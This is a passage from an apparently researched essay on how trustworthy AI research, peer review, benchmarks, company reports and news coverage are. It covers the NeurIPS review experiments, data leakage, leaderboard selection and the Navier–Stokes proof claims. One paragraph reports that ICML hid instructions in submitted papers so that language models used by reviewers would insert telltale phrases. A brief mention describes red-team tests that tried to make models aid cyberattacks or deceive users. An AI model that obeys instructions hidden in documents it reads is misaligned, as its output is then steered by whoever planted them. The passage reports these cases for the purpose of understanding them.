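|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

If each committee accepts a share p of the papers at random, they will disagree on this share:

2p(1 − p)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so they would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had chosen at random. They disagreed on 23%, which is worse than it sounds because they mostly agreed on papers that both rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. They agreed hardly more often than chance on which papers were best. One committee picked 29 to highlight and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

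Much of this disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

Cortes and Lawrence note that consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct, since two committees that judged papers only by counting their references would agree perfectly. They therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. The conclusion about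 poor papers is fairly safe, but the one about good papers is less certain, because accepted papers have similar scores, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and because citations measure attention as well as quality.

An acceptance therefore tells an outsider that a few experts found nothing badly wrong, and a rejection tells them very little.

### More papers than experts

In the two experiments, the NeurIPS committees disagreed about equally often in 2014 and 2021, even though the conference received more than five times as many papers in 2021. These results don't support researchers' frequent complaint that review has become noisier as conferences have grown. Since 2021, NeurIPS has more than tripled in size, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

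| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| ICLR listed reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| NeurIPS submissions | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 |
| NeurIPS listed reviewers | 13,640 | 20,518 | – |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and the 2026 reviewer count comes from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). The latest NeurIPS count comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), who expect ICLR to receive more than 60,000 papers for 2027. Conferences count submissions at different stages, so small differences between their counts mean little.

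In 2025 reviewer lists grew faster than the number of papers, but at ICLR in 2026 the number of papers rose 68% and the number of reviewers only 18%. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote its 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Finding qualified reviewers is harder than adding people to the list. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR accepted those papers at about half the usual rate, and it now lets each author submit only one such paper.

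Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this limit with a model they had fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, the limit saved about 4% of reviewers' hours and did not improve the choice of papers. In the same model, a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance with three reviews and 90% with eight. Quality in the model is whatever reviewers agree on, so the model can't detect a prejudice they all share.

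Reviewers have also started using AI, often against the rules. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent out so that a language model would put telltale phrases in its review. ICML then rejected hundreds of papers by reviewers who had broken its ban on AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the same conference that compared reviewers under a ban with reviewers allowed limited AI help. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI itself, because 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using it anyway, which made the two groups more alike.

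AI can also find real mistakes. Google offered ICML authors a program that gives feedback on drafts before submission. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report that 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who got useful feedback may have been more likely to respond, but three busy reviewers would surely have missed some of those gaps.

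### Code, replication and use by others

Releasing code lets other people rerun an experiment and look for bugs. The practice has spread, partly because conferences encouraged it. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from less than half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. But rerunning the original code reproduces any mistake in it, so a stricter test is to rewrite the program from the paper's description. Edward Raff tried this with 255 papers and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 63.5% of them. He chose papers that interested him, so the rate for the whole field could be higher or lower.

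A result can also fail to repeat because the original was partly luck. Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one program ten times to control a simulated body, changing only the random numbers it started from. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the averages differed so much that they could have come from two different methods. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer.

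In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all of which had passed peer review at leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those. The field may have made almost no progress for several years, even though each paper reported some.

Use by others is the slowest test and probably the best. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tried dozens of published improvements to the transformer in a single program and found that most made no meaningful difference. By then, people with no stake in the original paper had successfully used the transformer itself for translation, chatbots, images and protein structures.

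Even this test can show that a method works while leaving a false explanation of why it works in place. In 2015 two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. They thought it sped up training by keeping the distribution of those numbers stable. Thousands of researchers adopted the method, and it worked. Three years later, a group at MIT made the distributions unstable again, and training was still fast.

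NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official track for replication studies and says that careful studies that fail to reproduce a result are as valuable as those that confirm one. Until recently, researchers had little reason to spend months on a replication, because conferences mostly rewarded new methods.

### When test data leaks into training

A test shows how well a program handles new cases only if its training contained no information about those cases. Data leakage occurs when it did. Suppose a program recognises 70% of new X-rays correctly, but a fifth of the test images are also in its training data and it has memorised them. Its score will be:

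0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%

Leakage is often harder to notice than a duplicate. A hospital may put one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, or researchers may choose which measurements to use after looking at all the data, including the test cases.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews that found such errors across many sciences. The table gives some of the larger ones.

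| Field | Papers examined | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 62 | 62 |
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |

The reviewers in each field looked for different faults, and some probably chose topics they already suspected, so the table can't be used to estimate how common leakage is across science. It does show that leakage gets through review in fields with strong traditions of checking. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that claimed machine learning could predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods, and found that the advantage disappeared once they removed the leakage.

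Most of these papers apply machine learning to another science. Language models have the related problem of remembered benchmark answers.

### Fifty years of criticism from inside

AI researchers have complained about their own standards for almost as long as the field has existed. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", such as naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND", which may persuade the programmer that it understands something. He advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. He also complained that researchers described a half-finished program, promised a better version and never wrote it, and he said the field was "starving for a few carefully documented failures".

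Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who later funded the 2021 forecasting contest, published *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* in 2018. They identified four faults: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to find out which change produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and borrowing words with misleading everyday meanings. One of their examples of the first was the explanation given for batch normalisation. They admitted that their own papers had some of these faults.

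A more recent successor, *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024) by Gavin Leech and colleagues, lists more than forty ways to make a result look better than it is, many of them specific to language models. One is to write a careful prompt for your own model and a careless one for its rivals. The NeurIPS experiments contradict the 2026 blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, which went further and called conference review "already meaningless". In the 2021 experiment, each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 77% if both had chosen at random.

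The same complaint about names appears in 1976, in 2018 and in Mitchell's 2021 paper, so criticism alone has not ended the habit. Practice on code did improve within a year when conferences changed what they asked of authors.

### Why careful research looks slow

Most papers claim a small gain, because reviewers can easily reject a large claim that the evidence doesn't fully support. Small gains add up quickly. If ten papers each reduce a program's errors by 7%, and the methods work together, the error rate is halved:

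0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

None of the ten would interest a newspaper. Someone who read only their abstracts could reasonably think that the field was stuck.

Researchers also share credit widely. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, took attention from a 2014 paper on translation, a way of connecting layers from a 2015 paper on images, and a way of rescaling numbers from a 2016 paper. It cited all three. A historian could date the invention to any year from 2014 to 2017, and the choice affects how large the 2017 step looks.

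FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026* reports that authors must now describe the limits of their work and say whether their code and data are available. When Beygelzimer and colleagues filled in this checklist for their own experiment, they answered "No" on releasing all their data, because it would identify people. They also warned that some authors had put more effort into answering the more favourable committee. These admissions make their paper more trustworthy, though a hurried reader may see them as weaknesses.

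Peer review also takes months. Papers submitted to NeurIPS in late May 2021 got decisions in late September. If time horizons double every 89 days, the best model's horizon grows about 2.6-fold in those four months, so a paper that tests the latest models is out of date before it appears.

### Leaderboards and missing failures

Researchers and companies often break these norms. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a high ranking there is very good publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Companies could choose which scores to publish. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too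 high on average. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a competitor, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But the version of Llama 4 that ranked second in April 2025 was different from the one people could download, which ranked about 32nd.

Failures that nobody reports cause the same problem without any intention to mislead. Suppose 20 groups test a useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them sees it is:

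1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

One group writes a paper and the other groups move on to something else. NeurIPS has added a category for negative results, which should help if researchers think such papers will be good for their careers.

Researchers also usually frame their work positively. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and found that only 1% discussed how their work might do harm. Many of the papers were theoretical, and some may have had little harm to discuss, but their authors had plenty of space to describe benefits.

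### From papers to company reports

Frontier laboratories now announce most important models in blog posts and system cards, which describe a model's abilities, its dangers and the company's tests of both. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mix of text it was trained on and the computation used in training, but the company's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these. The average score on a yearly index of how much AI companies disclose, which Stanford researchers help to run, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the criteria had also become stricter.

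Outsiders need the training data to tell whether a model had seen the test questions, and ablations or training details to tell whether an improvement came from a new idea or from more computation. They often don't know how many versions the company tried before reporting a score. They can test a released model, but only while the company offers it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After protests it kept access open for researchers.

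Outsiders assessing an unreleased model depend on what the company lets them see, as METR did at Anthropic. Mathematics is partly an exception, because anyone can check a formal proof without knowing how the model that wrote it works. But *« De la pure folie »* reports that OpenAI supplied formal proofs for only about 42% of the main results in the 700 or so manuscripts it released in October 2026. Mathematicians objected that they would have to check the rest themselves.

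Unlike most conference papers, system cards often describe at length how a model behaved when testers tried to make it help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. A company can still choose ordinary peer review. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, after eight reviewers examined the paper. They asked for more detail about the training data, and DeepSeek added it.

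The laboratories defend their secrecy mainly by citing competition and safety. OpenAI gave both reasons in the GPT-4 report, and Anthropic cited competition to defend its cuts to METR's report. Safety is a strong reason to withhold details of how a model breaks into computers, but a weaker reason to withhold the model's size, which rivals can often estimate from its price and speed. Companies also can't wait four months for a conference when a model may be obsolete in six. None of these reasons justifies hiding how many versions a company tested before it published a score, since that number wouldn't help anyone build a model or attack a computer.

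## What news coverage leads people to expect

A frontier laboratory usually announces a result in a blog post, and most people hear about it from a reporter who had a few hours to read the post. Some coverage makes AI sound more advanced than it is, as critics complain. But in 2025 many articles described a slowdown while models were improving faster than they had before 2024, and the American public expects less progress from AI than experts do.

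### Counting articles

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 30 years of New York Times articles. Coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worries about losing control of AI, ethics and jobs became more common in later years, as did hopes for its use in medicine and education. An optimistic article can be correct, so tone is a poor measure of accuracy.

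In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

Lu Xian and colleagues later collected 24,827 articles about generative AI from around the world, dated January 2018 to November 2023. A program rated the articles' tone as mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were the most favourable, and those about regulation and security were the least. Coverage jumped whenever a company released something important. The sample ends before models learned to reason at length, so it can't show how reporters covered the faster progress since 2024.

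None of these researchers compared the articles with what the AI systems could do. They show that companies largely set the agenda for the coverage, but companies could do that and still describe their products accurately.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011.

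| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every release led to the same number of stories, the share of exaggerated advice in the news that followed an exaggerated release would be:

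(0.40 × 0.58) / (0.40 × 0.58 + 0.60 × 0.17) ≈ 69%

The same calculation gives 69% for causal claims and 83% for animal research. Reporters added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the press releases. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. Their study can't prove that the releases misled reporters, because press officers and reporters may both be inclined to exaggerate certain topics.

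The problem is probably worse in AI than in health research. A health reporter can compare the press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but when a laboratory announces a model, its blog post and system card are often the only documents available.

### What the public and the experts expect

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults, and between August and October it put many of the same questions to 1,013 experts who had presented or published at AI conferences. In the results, published in April 2025, 56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

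Most of these questions are about whether AI will be good for people, and someone can expect AI to be both very capable and very bad for them. The question about truck drivers is closer to a forecast. About 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with only 33% of the public. In the LEAP survey, the median member of the public expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2037, seven years later than the median expert. Even if news coverage has inflated the public's expectations of AI, they are no higher than the experts'.

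In a survey of AI researchers for the 2025 AAAI panel report, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. Only about 170 of the 475 respondents (36%) answered this part. The statement about perception didn't specify whose perception it meant. The answers about hype suggest that most respondents thought AI was overestimated, but researchers who thought the public was underestimating it should have disagreed with the statement too.

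### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded his work, demonstrated the perceptron to reporters. An IBM computer simulating a simple neural network learned, after about 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

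Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "happy bloodhounds", although the newspaper had attributed the expectation to the Navy and reported his own suggestion that perceptrons could explore other planets.

The check took eleven years. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what such a machine can't learn. The standard example is to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With inputs of 0 or 1 and weights w₁ and w₂, that requires:

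w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and θ ≥ 0

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the third can't hold. Networks with several layers don't have this limit, but at the time nobody had a practical way to train them.

The 1958 article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. Neural networks now do all three. The article gave no dates for these abilities, and a reader who expected them within a decade would have been wrong by about fifty years.

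### Ten Erdős problems, October 2025

Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said in a since-deleted post in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems by Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site marks a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers.

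An executive had posted the exaggerated claim directly on social media, so reporters could hardly have introduced the exaggeration. Checking the claim took about a day because anyone could look up the papers. TechCrunch's headline quoted the word "embarrassing", which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had used about the claim. The embarrassment also drew attention away from the useful thing GPT-5 had done, which was to find published solutions that the person keeping the list hadn't come across.

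OpenAI did better the following May, when an unreleased model produced a proof about a question Erdős had asked in 1946, which was how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the proof independently, nine of them wrote a companion paper, and Bloom was among those who verified it. The proof left the exact answer open, but it showed that AI could produce new mathematics, seven months after the October episode might have led people to conclude otherwise.

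### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

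OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Spanish newspaper Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived" but also reported that Gary Marcus disputed this. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A few days later, a headline in The Next Web attributed OpenAI's number to the harness and not the model.

Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7%, on two harnesses, are both real. The higher score is relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software, but the lower one is right for comparing Astra with other models or with earlier results. Even the lower score shows remarkably fast progress, because the best verified score had been about 30% in late July and 0.5% in March.

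### Navier–Stokes from claim to headline

On 8 September OpenAI said on a press call that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Next Web pointed out that the company had not yet published the proof. Some outlets reported the result as fact the same day, including Quanta Magazine (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*) and Semafor (*OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* has a cautious title but begins by saying that someone has solved a Millennium Prize Problem for the second time. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) wrote that AI "may have solved" it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) led with a dispute over whether OpenAI had benefited from unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster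 of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied that it had.

OpenAI then posted the paper and the Lean code, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that the details narrowed the claim. The official problem statement offers four ways to win the prize. Two require a proof that a smooth flow always stays smooth. The other two, C and D, require an example in which it breaks down, and both allow an outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force, designed to make the flow break down.

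*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that most experts had been working on the version without a force. Three mathematicians had by then posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that version. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had settled Clay's problem but not the most important question about the equations. So the boldest headlines were right about the prize problem as Clay had worded it, but would have led most readers to think mathematicians had learned whether a fluid with no force applied to it can break down.

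The headlines also left out how much OpenAI had attempted. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem and a few other important ones. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, of which about 130 billion went into the Navier–Stokes solution. The rest, more than half, went to other problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to another Millennium problem that day. The 88 hours cited in many reports covers only the one success. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid about $22 million for the Navier–Stokes work alone.

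### How far anyone has checked the proof

On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the Navier–Stokes problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute said the next day that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September that any outsider had audited the Lean code.

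On 6 October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code and the paper contain different proofs. To bound one quantity, the paper assumes control over four extra derivatives of a function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the two use different arguments and reach different bounds.

In their simplest example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but the original argument was still unsound.

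Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The best evidence for the written argument comes from two mathematicians at Fudan University. In November Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, completed a readable account of it, for which they claim no original contribution. The proof starts with a collapsing, swirling flow that almost satisfies the equations. Small, rapid oscillations cancel most of the error, and repeated corrections shrink what is left until a smooth outside force can account for it. As time t approaches 1, the highest speed in the fluid is at least:

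c / (1 − t)^((1 + δ)/2)

Here c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. The speed therefore grows without limit, and the lower bound slightly more than doubles whenever the remaining time falls to a quarter of its earlier value. Lei and Ren also reorganised several steps of the construction, which would be hard to do without understanding it. Their account is a preprint, so it also needs checking.

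| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can the equations break down with an outside force? | Very probably yes: there is a Lean proof, and no one has reported a fatal error |
| Is OpenAI's written proof correct? | Two mathematicians have rewritten it, but no journal is known to have accepted it |
| Will Clay award the prize? | No decision: OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it, and the two-year wait has not begun |
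| Can they break down without an outside force? | Claimed on 20 November, but outsiders can't fully check it yet |

The last claim comes from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who posted a 79-page paper written with the help of AI. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that a key step depends on a file of numerical data they had not released. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, confirms that Clay has not formally offered anyone the prize.

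### 722 manuscripts and a secret proof

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Todd later wrote that AI "had solved hundreds more important open problems", and linked to an article in The Economist whose web address says that OpenAI *claims* to have solved them. Todd is a careful writer and his article is about the accuracy of forecasts, but he still left out that qualification.

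The figure of 722 also doesn't show how much the manuscripts differ. If each unformalised manuscript had a 90% chance of being right, about 40 out of 400 would be wrong, and readers would have to work through them to find out which. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in late October complained that the laboratories were flooding the field with nearly unreadable papers, according to Hindustan Times.

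OpenAI handled its next large claim differently. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. It gave the proof to five physicists and kept the 1,147-page written version secret. Two weeks later the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the Lean code stated the right problem, and that they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The result also covers only the first half of the Millennium problem. The physicist Edward Witten guessed that the second half was still "pretty far off". The article explains these limits clearly, but someone who read only its title would not learn of them.

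### The plateau of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after months of raising expectations, and many users found it only a little better than the models they already had. Within days The New Yorker published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 could complete tasks more than three times as long as o1 could, and o1 had come out eight months earlier. At that rate, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four and a half months, compared with every seven months over the period since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points in the same eight months, a gain that would have taken a year at the pace before April 2024.

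In *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025), Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim explains the mistake well. Chatbots were already good enough for most people's questions, so better models made little difference to them. The largest gains were in agents that write software, which most journalists and policymakers never used. Pew's figures support this explanation, since only about a third of the American adults it surveyed had ever used a chatbot, let alone a coding agent.

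Frequent releases also made the gains less noticeable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 24 points, but users had already seen most of that rise in o1 and its successor o3. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, GPT-5 would have looked like an enormous leap.

In late 2024 The Information and other outlets reported that making models larger, without changing how they were trained, was bringing smaller improvements. They were largely right about pretraining, and perplexity figures that OpenAI published two years later are consistent with their reports. But it was a mistake to treat a slowdown in pretraining as a slowdown in AI, because laboratories were finding at the same time that training models to reason could bring large gains.

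### A revised forecast in the newspapers

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom it called a leading AI expert, had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The article made the delay look longer than it was by comparing his new median dates with the 2027 date in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The scenario's date was what Todd calls a modal forecast, the single most likely outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 16% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. A reporter who compares the two dates will find a delay of almost three years, even though the forecaster hasn't changed her mind.

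Kokotajlo and his colleagues contributed to the confusion by titling their scenario "AI 2027" when their median forecasts were later than 2027. But newspapers also treated the group's revised forecasts as evidence that AI was slowing down, although the revision came mostly from changes to the group's model.

### Who is responsible

Companies have financial reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge announced a proof of that hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in the same week as Anthropic's stock market listing. Independent mathematicians certified the Riemann proof within a day, so suspicious timing doesn't mean a claim is false.

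A company can also mislead people without saying anything untrue. It can announce its successes but not the problems its model failed to solve, or give early access to famous experts whose names will impress reporters. OpenAI's own mathematical advisers recommended that companies publish how they select problems. They also recommended that companies stop choosing individuals for early access, because of the risk of "borrowed reputation and biased selection", in the words of UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

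Reporters work quickly and sometimes get the facts wrong. Semafor wrote that OpenAI had launched its agents on 28 August, but OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour on 1 September. Hindustan Times relayed an Associated Press report that Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to International Business Times, the figure was a joke, and he apologised for it. The same Hindustan Times article described the independent certification of his Lean proof. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) said that nobody outside his team had reported confirming that the code expressed the right problem.

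Such errors are careless but don't consistently favour the companies. For individual results, the exaggeration seems to come mostly from the people making the claim. The Navy and Rosenblatt supplied the predictions about the perceptron, an OpenAI executive made the claim about Erdős, and OpenAI promoted the higher ARC-AGI-3 score. Sumner's figures show that universities also exaggerate, even though they have no share price. Three famous announcements are a weak sample, but they are consistent with Sumner's much larger sample.

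The plateau stories were bad for business, so the companies can't be their main cause. A surprising reversal makes a better story than another year of steady gains, and critics who had long predicted a slowdown were ready to explain it. OpenAI also contributed by promising so much for GPT-5. The press therefore seems to repeat other people's exaggerations about single results but to make more of its own errors about the pace of the whole field, where it has no press release to rely on.

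### What coverage does to readers

Researchers know much more about what newspapers print than about how it changes people's expectations of AI. The most relevant experiments concern other subjects. In 2014 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people the same article under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen very slightly in the past year after falling by much more over a decade. A headline about the rise was accurate but misleading. Such headlines affected what people remembered and concluded, even though they had read the whole article. This suggests that the qualifications further down in the Navier–Stokes reports helped readers less than their writers hoped.

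Lewis Bott and colleagues reported in 2019 that adding caveats to science stories made people more careful about the conclusions but no less interested in the stories. A randomised trial with real health press releases, published the same year, suggested that cautious claims can reach the news without reducing coverage.

Even accurate coverage of AI leaves readers with a hard inference to make. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes two opposite reactions to the same accurate news, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for such AI. The article also considers a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding.

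Researchers could easily test how much the reporting itself matters by showing a random half of a sample a headline with Astra's 99.9% and the other half one with its 62.7%, then asking everyone when they expect AI to do their job. Without such experiments, it is unclear whether the low expectations in the Pew and LEAP surveys come from plateau stories, distrust of companies or people's own experience with chatbots.
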